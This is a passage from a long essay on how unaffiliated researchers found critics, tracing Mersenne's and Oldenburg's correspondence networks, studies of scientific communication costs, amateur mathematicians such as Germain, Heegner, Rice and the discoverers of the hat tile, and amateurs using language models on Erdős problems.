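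Finding such a number is much harder. Someone testing every number in turn would find 120 and 672, then nothing until 523,776. Working backwards is quicker. The ratio of the sum of all the divisors to the number itself must be 3, and each prime power in the number contributes its own factor to that ratio. A factor of 32 contributes 63/32. Since 63 is 9 × 7, it helps to include a 7, which contributes 8/7 and brings the ratio to 9/4. Including a 3 contributes 4/3, which brings the ratio to exactly 3. Multiplying 32, 7 and 3 gives 672. Starting from 512 leads in the same way to 523,776. Most starting points fail, so the search still takes judgement and patience.

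In 1631 Descartes was asked for other numbers like 120, whose proper divisors sum to twice the number, and he answered that he had no idea. In 1638 Sainte-Croix and Frenicle included a similar question in a challenge to him, and this time he worked on it. He told Mersenne that turning his method into a rule others could follow would take time, and that half a dozen numbers might please him just as much. The first three were 30,240, 32,760 and 23,569,920, and the proper divisors of each of the six sum to three times the number.

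The last of these equals 2⁹ × 3³ × 5 × 11 × 31, so its divisors sum to 1,023 × 40 × 6 × 12 × 32 = 94,279,680. Subtracting the number itself leaves 70,709,760, as Descartes said. A correspondent who distrusted him, or had never heard of him, could confirm this in a few minutes. The number was also too large for him to have found by trying candidates one by one, so it was evidence that he had a method. Hardy reasoned similarly about Ramanujan's formulas.

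People who posed these challenges usually knew the answer already. When somebody suggested testing his method on unsolved questions, Descartes objected that geometers did not pose questions they could not solve themselves. Goldstein argues that the challenges, which historians have sometimes treated as childish rivalry, suited people who did not entirely trust one another. Little of this mathematics reached print, and Fermat complained that someone in Paris was taking credit for discoveries that others had sent him. Answering a challenge with a number let an author show that he had a method without giving it away. A challenge also showed how hard a result was. Fermat offered to send Gilles de Roberval, a mathematician in Paris, whatever proofs he wanted, but asked him to attempt the propositions first and say what he thought of them.

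The correspondents also expected answers. Fermat wrote to Mersenne that he would rather look ignorant by answering badly than rude by not answering. People who wanted to drop a question usually gave the person waiting a reason, often through Mersenne. A stranger who writes to a professor today can't count on getting an answer or a reason for not getting one.

The question about numbers like 120 drew little response in 1631, but by 1634 several examples were known, and by 1638 various people claimed to have systematic ways of producing them. This work led Fermat and Frenicle to study which numbers can divide a power of two plus or minus one, and from 1642 questions about primes also circulated. Newcomers could still ask Mersenne how to add up a number's divisors, and his books carried the solutions to people outside the network.

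Goldstein concludes that the network favoured answers that people could exhibit, at the expense of proofs. Fermat asked his correspondents for two cubes that add up to a cube, knowing that there are none. This is the simplest case of the theorem for which the Göttingen Academy later received thousands of false proofs. Nobody could answer the question by sending a number, and a proof would have been much harder to judge. In 1643 he asked Frenicle and another correspondent, Saint-Martin, for a right-angled triangle with whole-number sides in which the longest side is a square and the other two add up to a square. Mersenne reported to Fermat that they suspected another impossible question and had lost interest. To win them back, Fermat had to produce the triangle. Its sides are 1,061,652,293,520, 4,565,486,027,761 and 4,687,298,610,289, and it is the smallest such triangle.

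A numerical answer also couldn't settle whether a question was worth asking. Frenicle once disguised an arithmetical problem as one about lenses, asking for a line that would serve as the long axis of a given number of ellipses and no more. Descartes sent a general formula and dismissed the "no more" as a matter of exceptions, although for Frenicle that was the whole difficulty. The exchange turned sour, and Descartes ended it by calling the question neither beautiful nor ingenious.

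### Organised criticism before publication

Descartes argued in the *Meditations on First Philosophy* that God exists and that the mind is distinct from the body. Because no calculation could show whether he was right, he and Mersenne collected objections to the manuscript and printed them, with his replies, in the same volume.

According to the historian of philosophy Ariew, Descartes at first planned for Mersenne to show the manuscript to only three or four trusted theologians. Their approval would be enough for Descartes to dedicate the book to the Sorbonne, the theology faculty in Paris, and ask for its protection. Descartes also asked two Dutch friends for objections, and they passed the request to a priest, Johannes Caterus. Mersenne received Caterus's objections and Descartes's replies along with the manuscript, so the critics he approached next could see how such an exchange worked.

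Mersenne approached a much less cautious group than Descartes had first proposed. It included Thomas Hobbes, who thought that everything real is a body; Pierre Gassendi, a priest who was reviving ancient atomism; and Antoine Arnauld, a theologian still in his twenties. Mersenne wrote the second set of objections himself, presenting it as gathered from various theologians and philosophers, and may have written part of the sixth. The book appeared in 1641 with six sets, and the next edition added a seventh by the Jesuit Pierre Bourdin.

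Arnauld's best-known objection shows what the procedure could achieve. Descartes held that we can be certain that whatever we perceive clearly and distinctly is true, because God exists and does not deceive us. Arnauld pointed out that we are certain of God's existence only because we perceive it clearly and distinctly, so the argument seems circular. Descartes replied that we need God's guarantee only for conclusions we remember having proved, and not while we have the proof in view. Philosophers still disagree about whether that answer works, but the book's first readers in 1641 knew where a capable critic thought it was weakest and how Descartes defended it.

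Descartes had the last word in each exchange, but Gassendi finished a long rejoinder in March 1642. According to Anfray, another historian of philosophy, it circulated in manuscript, which offended Descartes, though he did not bother to answer it at the time. It came out in Amsterdam in 1644 and ran to 319 pages. Descartes was also famous by 1640, and Mersenne had been his friend for well over a decade. Mersenne probably could not have persuaded Hobbes and Gassendi to spend weeks on an unknown author's treatise.

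### A draper introduces himself to the Royal Society

Antonie van Leeuwenhoek was unknown and had less education than nearly anyone in Mersenne's circle. He had kept a draper's shop in Delft, worked for the city government, and read only Dutch. By 1671 he was making very small single lenses good enough to study the sting of a bee. The Royal Society in London, a chartered group of natural philosophers, was the obvious audience, but England and the Dutch Republic were at war.

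De Graaf, who already corresponded with the Society, persuaded Leeuwenhoek to write down some observations and sent them to its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, on 28 April 1673. Oldenburg translated them, read them to the members on 7 May by the English calendar, and printed them twelve days later in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal he had founded in 1665. He replied to de Graaf that the members approved of Leeuwenhoek's diligence and precision and wanted drawings of the sting. He also suggested that Leeuwenhoek examine a hen's egg under de Graaf's direction.

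De Graaf died that August, aged 32, but by then the diplomat and poet Constantijn Huygens had also sent a recommendation for Leeuwenhoek to London. The *1673* page of the website Lens on Leeuwenhoek quotes the recommendation, in which Huygens described him as unlearned but "exceedingly curious and industrious", and as always willing to have the learned correct him. But Leeuwenhoek told Oldenburg that he had long declined to write because he had no style, had been brought up in trade, and did not feel inclined to put up with blame or refutation.

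An introduction like de Graaf's raises the share of good work among the letters that reach a reader, which an author cannot do alone. If a careful reading takes five hours, and one in ten letters passed on by a trusted friend deserves it rather than one in 500, the reader spends 50 hours to find each good letter instead of 2,500. The friend has to sort the letters and risks some credibility with each introduction.

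Oldenburg then kept sending Leeuwenhoek questions. He asked him to look at saliva, sweat and hair, doubted his claim that many substances consist of little globules, and advised him to get help from knowledgeable people. Leeuwenhoek wrote to him 27 times in just over four years and got at least 15 replies. According to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Henry Oldenburg*, he kept up with his mail by never opening a letter without pen, ink and paper ready to answer it, and by making "one letter answer another", using what one correspondent had told him to reply to the next.

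The language barrier slowed criticism. In 1676 the botanist Nehemiah Grew, a skilled microscopist, answered one of Leeuwenhoek's letters point by point, in a response longer than the original. That October, Leeuwenhoek wrote to Oldenburg that he was pleased with Grew's remarks but could not understand them, and would reply once he had a translation.

### From testimony to repetition

In September 1674 Leeuwenhoek reported tiny animals swimming in water from a nearby lake. Oldenburg printed that letter but then became cautious. He published only three of Leeuwenhoek's next twelve letters, and none that mentioned the animals (Lane, 2015, *The unseen world*). In a much longer letter of October 1676, Leeuwenhoek described them in rainwater, well water, seawater and water in which pepper had been steeping, and put their number at more than a million in a single drop of pepper-water. He later said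 he could truthfully have given a number eight times as high, but had held back for fear that nobody would believe him.

Oldenburg read the letter to the Society over three meetings in February 1677 and printed less than half of it. The members twice asked for Leeuwenhoek's method of observing so that they could confirm what he had seen. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *1677* treats his letter of 23 March as an answer, but Lane writes that he never described his microscopical methods. Both may be right, if he explained how he had estimated the numbers but not how he made and used his lenses. Grew tried to repeat the observations that spring and failed. Christiaan Huygens, the astronomer and Constantijn's son, wrote from Paris that he had looked for some of the things Leeuwenhoek described and not found them, and suspected "illusions of his sight".

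Leeuwenhoek responded by collecting witnesses. On 5 October 1677 he sent the Society statements that eight people had signed between May and August. They were three clergymen, a notary, a lawyer, a doctor, a medical student and a man named Aldert Hodenpijl. Two Lutheran pastors saw at least 200 animals in one-fiftieth of their sample, or at least 10,000 in all. The student reported 20,000 in an amount of pepper-water no bigger than a millet grain. The notary, the doctor and the lawyer counted more than 500 in each of 90 parts, or over 45,000.

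None of the eight witnesses was a natural philosopher. Lane, following the historian Steven Shapin, explains that a gentleman's word counted as evidence in itself, and suggests that Leeuwenhoek needed so many witnesses partly because he was not a gentleman. Their statements were good evidence that he had not made the animals up. They could not rule out Huygens's suspicion that Leeuwenhoek's lenses or lighting produced an illusion, because every visitor would have seen the same illusion.

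In October the Society asked Robert Hooke, whose illustrated book *Micrographia* had made microscopy fashionable in 1665, to look for the animals with other instruments. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke's Three Tries* follows his attempts through the minutes. On 1 November, the day the members heard the statements from Delft, he examined ordinary pump water in hair-thin glass tubes and found nothing. A week later he tried a better microscope and water in which pepper had stood for two or three days, and again found nothing. On 15 November, after the pepper had been in the water for nine or ten days, the members saw great numbers of tiny animals swimming. The minutes list nine witnesses, including Christopher Wren and Grew, and record that there was "no longer any doubt" of the discovery.

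Hooke later wondered whether he had failed at first because of the lighting, the November weather or even because Holland suited such creatures better than England, but he thought it most likely that the animals had not yet developed. This fits Leeuwenhoek's own record, since he had often looked at his samples daily for a week before anything appeared. Hooke might easily have given up after the second attempt, and it would then have seemed that Leeuwenhoek had misled himself and eight of his neighbours.

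Hooke published his methods in 1678, and two years later the Society elected Leeuwenhoek a fellow. Huygens changed his mind after visiting Delft and seeing the animals. Checking Leeuwenhoek's animals took more than a year, with one failed attempt by Grew and three attempts by Hooke, the best-equipped microscopist in London, while checking Descartes's largest number took only a few multiplications. The Society made that effort partly because Leeuwenhoek had sent it uncontroversial observations for four years before most members took an interest in the strange ones.

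### Indiscretion and dependence on one person

An intermediary knows what each correspondent has said in confidence, and Mersenne was not always discreet. He let Descartes know that Isaac Beeckman, the Dutch schoolmaster who had drawn Descartes into mathematical physics, was claiming credit for some of Descartes's early ideas about music, and Descartes broke with Beeckman over it. Working by letter also did not keep the peace as Mersenne had hoped it would. Fermat and Descartes fell out over how to find tangents to curves, and each had supporters in Paris who kept the quarrel going.

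Oldenburg had similar trouble. In 1667 the government locked him in the Tower of London on suspicion of "dangerous designs and practices", probably because he had criticised the conduct of the war with the Dutch. Some Londoners thought worse of him afterwards. Hooke attacked him in 1675 and 1676 over what he printed in the *Transactions*, but the Society's council sided with Oldenburg.

He was also badly paid. In 1667 he had at least thirty correspondents, and his income from the *Transactions* had never exceeded £40 a year. The Society first gave him a salary, also £40, in 1669, seven years after he became secretary. He owned the journal, paid the printer himself and filled it largely from his own correspondence.

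When Oldenburg died suddenly in September 1677, the Society kept its members, meetings and charter, but its journal, the *Transactions*, was in trouble. According to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *1678*, nobody else had the contacts to find new articles or the money to print them. Hooke argued for giving the journal up and Grew for continuing it. Grew published some issues from Oldenburg's backlog, but they stopped in 1678. Hooke's replacement, *Philosophical Collections*, appeared irregularly from 1679 to 1682. According to *Oldenburg and the art of Scientific Communication* (1965), the *Transactions* resumed only in 1683, under another editor.

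Leeuwenhoek had to write to the Society's president to ask where he should send his letters. Hooke then printed two of them in his own book, apparently without asking him, and Leeuwenhoek told Grew that he would rather be published in the *Transactions*. He was well enough known by then to wait, but someone whose first letter had reached London that autumn might have given up.

### What happens when contact is cut or made easier

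These cases show how particular people found critics, but not how much contact matters to scientists in general. Economists have estimated its effect by comparing researchers who lost or gained contacts against similar researchers who did not.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how the First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its partners, a separation that an Allied boycott prolonged until 1926. Arrival stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 in 1917. Delivery of *Nature*, from Britain, slowed from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

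The economists combined lists of the world's university scientists with the papers in 160 leading journals. After 1914 the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from the author's own country. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before, so the fall was probably due to their being unaware of the new papers rather than to hostility.

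To measure the effect on output, the economists compared fields that had relied on different countries for their most important research. Before the war, American biochemists had depended heavily on German work, while American biologists had relied more on work done at home. The economists estimated that biochemists' output of papers in the leading journals fell by about 30% relative to biologists'. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The results held when the economists left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. Scientists in the affected fields also did not die in greater numbers than others.

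Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied the opposite change, the spread of BITNET. This early computer network gave American universities email, mailing lists and file transfer from 1981 on. Universities joined in different years, so Agrawal and Goldfarb could check whether a pair of universities published together more often once both were connected. They followed 270 universities, or 36,315 possible pairs, in seven electrical engineering journals until 1991.

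Once both universities had joined, collaboration between them rose by about 40%, after allowing for changes in the size and funding of their departments. It did not rise before they joined or when only one of them had, which makes it less likely that the increase came from ambitious universities doing more of everything. The largest increase, 133%, was between top-ranked and middle-ranked universities, and among those pairs it was greatest for universities near each other. In a typical year only about one pair in 750 published anything together, so the 40% rise amounts to roughly seven more collaborating pairs in every 10,000.

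Neither study included anyone without a university or employer, so these results don't show that an isolated researcher could gain 30% or 40% from better contact. American biochemists in 1917 had laboratories, salaries and nearby colleagues, and lost mainly the chance to read German papers and meet their authors. An unaffiliated researcher today can read most new work in many fields within days but may still have nobody to criticise a draft. Iaria and colleagues measured the effect of losing access to new knowledge, and nobody can work out the effect of losing criticism from their figures.

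The BITNET results are more relevant but not altogether encouraging. Agrawal and Goldfarb looked up the careers of researchers in 163 of the collaborations and found that a significant fraction had earlier been at the same institution, most often as professor and student. Email seems to have helped people work with those they already knew, and the advantage of living nearby also suggests this. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, a later paper, is more hopeful. It reports that patents by university-connected inventors rose substantially after BITNET arrived, and attributes the rise mainly to new teams. There was no such rise among corporate inventors with no university connection, who were outside the network.

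*Communication costs in science* (2024) examines NSFNET, a faster network that the US National Science Foundation built in the 1980s. Papers from connected institutions gained over 10% more citations on average, but the gains were mostly at middle-ranked and top institutions. Citations also shifted from other fields towards the author's own, which does little to help someone trying to reach a discipline from outside.

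Britain's postal reform of 1840 is a better match for unaffiliated researchers, because it let anyone send a letter anywhere in the country for a penny. Earlier rates had depended on distance. An estimate in *July 2022 Updates* (Clancy, 2022) puts the price of a one-page letter from London to Edinburgh at 10 to 20% of a professor's daily salary before the reform and 1% or less afterwards. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues compare distant towns, where the price fell most, with nearby ones. They conclude that cheaper letters increased the exchange of scientific knowledge and the development of new ideas. But they trace this through citations in the *Philosophical Transactions* and patents, so their data leave out anyone whose letters led to neither.

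Cheap communication makes it easier to send work to a stranger, but the stranger still has to decide whether to read it. Mersenne and Oldenburg could get work read because they knew who was interested in what, and their correspondents trusted them enough to reply. Running these networks took up much of their working lives. Mersenne could do this because his order housed and fed him, whereas Oldenburg did it for years with no salary from the Society. The work they circulated also had to be something a reader could assess without the author present, by checking a number, repeating an observation or answering an argument.

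## Amateur mathematicians and their professional partners

A mathematician without good readers may leave mistakes in the work because nobody competent goes through it with them, or may write a correct proof that has no effect because the people who could use it don't know about it or don't believe it. Sophie Germain's essays on elasticity contained mistakes that she could not fix alone. Kurt Heegner and Thomas Royen had correct proofs that few people took up at first, and Heegner died before his was accepted. Marjorie Rice and David Smith had far less training than any of them but did better, because professionals took up their work almost at once.

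### Sophie Germain's three essays

Germain (1776–1831) could not attend the École Polytechnique in Paris, which did not admit women, so she studied from its lecture notes and wrote to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange under a man's name. In 1809 the science section of the Institut de France offered a prize for a mathematical theory of vibrating elastic surfaces. The physicist Ernst Chladni had recently shown Parisians that sand on a vibrating plate collects in regular patterns that nobody could predict.

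Germain sent in the only entry by the deadline of October 1811. She assumed that a plate resists bending in proportion to the sum of its curvatures in two perpendicular directions. This was a good starting point, but she had taught herself the calculus she needed and derived the wrong equation. Lagrange, one of the judges, worked out what her assumption implied for a flat plate:

∂²*z*/∂*t*² + *k*²(∂⁴*z*/∂*x*⁴ + 2∂⁴*z*/∂*x*²∂*y*² + ∂⁴*z*/∂*y*⁴) = 0,

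where *z* is the height of the plate at the point (*x*, *y*) and time *t*, and *k* depends on its material and thickness. Adrien-Marie Legendre, another judge, told her about the problem that December.

She therefore had an excellent reader within about two months, but nobody to go through her next draft before she submitted it. The Institute set a new deadline for 1813, by which time Lagrange had died. Her second essay showed that his equation accounted for several of Chladni's patterns and earned an honourable mention, but it still did not derive the equation properly. Her third won the prize in January 1816, though the judges were still not satisfied with her reasoning. Hardy and Ramanujan exchanged several rounds of objections in less time than she had to wait for one round from the judges.

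She also had trouble getting credit. Siméon Denis Poisson, who was developing a rival theory, published it in 1814 without naming her, and she paid to print her own in 1821. When she submitted a revision a few years later, the academicians thought it inadequate but did not want to reject it as they would have rejected a man's. Augustin-Louis Cauchy advised her to publish it, which was polite but did not correct its mistakes. In 1850, Gustav Kirchhoff worked out the accepted theory, including what happens at a plate's edges.

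### Correct proofs that few people took up

Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin who had worked in radio engineering, published a proof in 1952 that settled a question going back to Gauss. Every ordinary whole number breaks up into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the factors breaks up any further. Mathematicians knew nine values of *d* for which the system built on √−*d* keeps unique factorisation: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. By 1934 they had shown there could be at most one more.

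Heegner proved that there was none. The heart of his argument turned the question into another one, namely which whole numbers satisfy

*y*² = 2*x*(*x*³ + 1).

There are six solutions: (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 6) and (2, −6). They correspond to the values 3, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163, and the other three values are easier to handle separately. Anyone can confirm in a minute that the six pairs satisfy the equation. The derivation of the equation was much harder to check, because it used a difficult theory of special functions and relied on an old textbook by Heinrich Weber, parts of which specialists thought were unproved.

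The paper appeared in a respected journal, *Mathematische Zeitschrift*, so Heegner had passed the sort of test that the Göttingen Academy set for Fermat proofs. Specialists still believed the proof had a gap, and for more than ten years nobody checked it closely enough to learn how serious the gap was. Heegner died in 1965. Alan Baker and Harold Stark then found their own proofs, and in the late 1960s Stark, Max Deuring and Bryan Birch reexamined Heegner's. They found it essentially right, and Stark concluded that the gap was easy to fill. Mathematicians now put Heegner's name on the theorem and on "Heegner points", which Birch developed from other ideas in the paper, but all this credit came after Heegner's death.

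Royen was a retired statistics professor from a small German university of applied sciences, not an amateur, but he worked outside the group of people trying to prove the Gaussian correlation inequality. Suppose that darts scatter around the centre of a target in a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and that a circle and a rectangle are drawn around the same centre. The inequality states that the chance that a dart hits both shapes is at least the chance that it hits the circle multiplied by the chance that it hits the rectangle. The same should hold in any number of dimensions, for any two convex shapes symmetric about the centre.

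Mathematicians had been trying to prove the general statement since the 1970s. In July 2014 Royen, then 67, saw how to prove it with fairly ordinary tools. He restated the problem in terms of two groups of random quantities and multiplied the correlations between the groups by a number τ. When τ is 0, the groups are independent and the two sides of the inequality are equal. When τ is 1, the problem is the original one. Royen showed that the chance of hitting both shapes never falls as τ rises from 0 to 1, which proves the inequality.

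Royen sent the proof to Donald Richards, a statistician at Pennsylvania State University who had worked on the problem for decades. Richards saw at once that it was right and helped him retype it in the format mathematicians use. Royen had an ideal first reader within weeks, but the news hardly spread. He had written the original in Microsoft Word and published it in an obscure journal on whose editorial board he sat. Bo'az Klartag, a mathematician at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, received it along with two other claimed proofs, found a mistake in the one he checked, and put the others aside, including Royen's. Recognition came after December 2015, when Rafał Latała and Dariusz Matlak in Warsaw wrote up the argument for specialists under Royen's name.

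Heegner needed a reader who would repair a small gap in his proof, and Royen needed one other specialists would listen to. Neither proof was lost for good, because a correct proof stays correct until someone recognizes it.

### Marjorie Rice's pentagons

Three regular pentagons that meet at a point leave a gap of 36°, too small for a fourth, but some irregular pentagons cover the plane without gaps. In 1968 the mathematician Richard Kershner listed eight types of convex ones and claimed there were no others. Martin Gardner described the list in his *Scientific American* column in July 1975, and a reader, Richard James, soon sent him a type missing from it.

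Rice, a homemaker in San Diego who had studied mathematics only at school, read about this and started looking for more. The five angles of a pentagon add up to 540°. Wherever corners meet in a tiling, their angles must add up to 360°, or 180° if they meet along another tile's side. Rice invented her own notation for recording which corners and sides could go together, and worked through the combinations in her kitchen. In February 1976 she sent Gardner a new type of pentagon that tiles the plane.

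Gardner forwarded Rice's work to Doris Schattschneider, a mathematician at Moravian College in Pennsylvania who studied tilings. She had to decode the notation first, but could then confirm the result with a drawing and some simple arithmetic. By the end of 1977 Rice had found three more types. Schattschneider explained them in ordinary mathematical language in a 1978 article and credited Rice.

Rice could refute Kershner's claim without a difficult proof, because a single new pentagon was enough. Finding more pentagons could not show that the list was now complete. Rolf Stein found a fourteenth type in 1985, and a team using a computer found a fifteenth in 2015. Two years later Michaël Rao announced a computer-assisted proof that there are no others.

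### How four people found and proved the hat

A tiling is periodic if you can slide the whole pattern in two different directions so that it lands exactly on itself, as with square bathroom tiles. Some sets of tiles can cover the plane, but never periodically. In the 1970s Roger Penrose found such sets with only two shapes, and for about fifty years nobody knew whether a single shape could do the same.

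David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, made shapes for fun by joining small pieces of a grid on a computer, then cut copies out of card. In November 2022 he found one that looked a little like a hat. It consists of eight kites from the grid made by laying a pattern of hexagons over a pattern of triangles. The copies fitted together over a growing area, but Smith could not find a repeating pattern. An amateur could make this discovery because there are only several hundred ways to join eight such kites, and trying one out takes more patience than theory.

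When Smith got stuck trying to build larger patches, he emailed a drawing to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo. Kaplan recalls in *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles* (2025) that they already knew each other online through a shared interest in tilings. Kaplan also had software that calculated a shape's Heesch number, the number of complete rings of copies that fit around one tile. This number is finite for a shape that cannot cover the plane, and the largest finite value anyone had found was six. Kaplan got ten rings around the hat and then sixteen, according to *Planar aperiodic tile sets* (2023). This was good evidence that the hat covered the plane, but no number of rings could prove it, let alone prove that the pattern never repeats.

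Smith soon found a second promising shape, the turtle, made of ten kites. Early in 2023 Kaplan brought in Chaim Goodman-Strauss, a mathematician who specialised in tilings of this kind, and Joseph Myers, a software developer in Cambridge with a doctorate in combinatorics. Myers, who like Smith had no university post, worked out a proof within weeks.

*An aperiodic monotile* (2023) shows that in any tiling by hats, every hat belongs to exactly one of four kinds of cluster. These clusters combine into larger clusters that fit together in the same ways, and those combine into larger ones still, without end. This hierarchy lets the tiling cover the whole plane and prevents the pattern from repeating. A slide that left the tiling unchanged would have to carry the clusters of every size onto one another, but the clusters eventually become too large for a slide of any fixed distance to do that.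 Proving that every tiling has this structure required checking a very large number of cases, which two of the four collaborators did with programs they had written separately.

The paper also contains a shorter proof that the pattern cannot repeat, for which Smith's turtle was useful. Myers noticed that the hat and the turtle belong to a continuous family, in which changing the side lengths turns one shape into another. The hat has sides of two lengths. Shrinking the short sides to nothing turns any tiling by hats into a tiling by a simpler shape made of equilateral triangles, and shrinking the long sides gives another such shape. One of these two simpler shapes has two thirds of the area of the other.

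If the hat tiling repeated, both simpler tilings would too. The four mathematicians showed that the repeat distances in one would then be a scaled copy of those in the other, with their squares in the ratio 2 to 3 because of the areas. This cannot happen on grids of equilateral triangles. The square of the distance between two points on such a grid is a multiple of *x*² + *xy* + *y*² for whole numbers *x* and *y*, and such an expression always contains the factor 2 an even number of times. The different spacing of the two grids adds only a factor of 3. A ratio of 2 to 3 would need an odd number of 2s in one of the squares, so the hat tiling cannot repeat.

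The four posted their paper in March 2023, about four months after Smith's email, and put Smith's name first. Some people objected that hat tilings need both the hat and its mirror image, which they counted as two shapes. Within months the four had found the "spectre", which needs no mirror images.

### Amateurs with AI on the Erdős problems

Rice and Smith could leave the hardest proofs to others. Since late 2025, people with little training have also been producing proofs by asking language models for them. Much of the evidence about how this works comes from erdosproblems.com, where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or made popular. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

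Bloom had added a comment section a year earlier, and it also helped outsiders who did not use AI. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on Problem 1102 in November 2025. Later that day Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, replied that the argument had a flaw. After a quick exchange, van Doorn convinced him that it did not.

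That December Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. Price had no mathematics degree. Quanta Magazine reports that he left college before finishing, while Castelvecchi (2026) writes in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that he had yet to attend university. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a proof for Problem 333, which he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

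Their next announcement, on 4 January 2026, held up better. For Problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument, and a program called Aristotle turned it into a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes what other people then had to do. The site's statement of the problem was vague, so they had to work out what Erdős had probably meant. KoishiChan, a user who was good at finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, found none this time. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT write up the formal proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

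### From one prompt to a paper with eight authors

Price had his biggest success in April 2026 with Problem 1196. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is at least *x*, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had shown only that the limit was no higher than about 1.399.

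Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Price, knowing none of this history, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon. A single prompt produced an answer that looked right. He sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it.

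The published version, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), explains the idea in terms of probability. A process starts from a large number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime. From 12, for instance, it has about a 28% chance of dividing by 2, 28% by 4 and 44% by 3. Every number it reaches divides all the earlier ones, so it can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. With a suitable choice of starting points, the chance of passing through a large number *a* is about 1/(*a* log *a*). The score is therefore roughly the sum of the probabilities of events of which at most one can happen, and that sum cannot be more than 1.

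Mathematicians already knew the formula behind this process, but everyone who had worked on the problem had started with a different step. The human authors also used the new method to prove several related conjectures, and software from the company Math Inc. produced a Lean-verified proof of the original conjecture. Alexeev and colleagues state that the model generated the first proof and that people wrote and reviewed the final ones. The eight authors are listed alphabetically, with Price between Lichtman and Tao.

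Unlike Smith, who could see that his tiles fitted together, Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. He asks fresh copies of the chatbot to look for errors and repeats this until a solution seems to work. Castelvecchi reports that these checks still miss many errors and flag some that do not exist. Barreto's main contribution was therefore to find mathematicians able and willing to read the proofs.

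### Wrong answers and old results

A team led by Google DeepMind published figures that include a model's failures as well as its successes. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Their system, Aletheia, checked its own answers and put forward 212 of them as possibly correct. Mathematicians, including Barreto, could give a clear verdict on 200:

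| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The team thought that none of the five was worth a research paper by itself, and that some were no harder than graduate exercises. Finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem took longer than checking the mathematics, and the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five in the process. Lean could not have helped with this, since it also accepts correct proofs of badly worded or long-solved problems.

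Problem 397 shows how easily such a result can look new. Aletheia found a counterexample, and somebody using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same one independently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) notes that the problem had appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Volunteers kept a wider record on a wiki that Tao started, with data up to 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 problems for which the wiki attributes the result to AI working with little human help and lists no comparable earlier work. For another 24, someone later found such work, and 116 involved substantial collaboration between people and AI. The categories overlap and include partial solutions, incorrect solutions and results from companies, so the counts do not show how often amateurs succeed.

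Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. They name three famous exceptions, including the unit distance problem, which an unreleased OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Until then, most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom. In a test on 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August, with a budget of $300 each, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

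### Who still reads the proofs

Amateurs can now produce proofs faster than experts can check them. After the publicity about Problem 1196, Tao wrote that nearly twenty claimed solutions were awaiting assessment, up from one or two at most. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody had read or would ever read.

The site has also lost some of the people best able to judge this work. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them, and Tao has stepped back from the community to do other work. Van Doorn has found a way to contribute without outdoing the models. He credits AI with the ideas in many of his recent papers, but works through its proofs until he understands them, then simplifies and generalises them. He used to do mathematics alone in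 his room, and now people write to ask him to work on problems with them.

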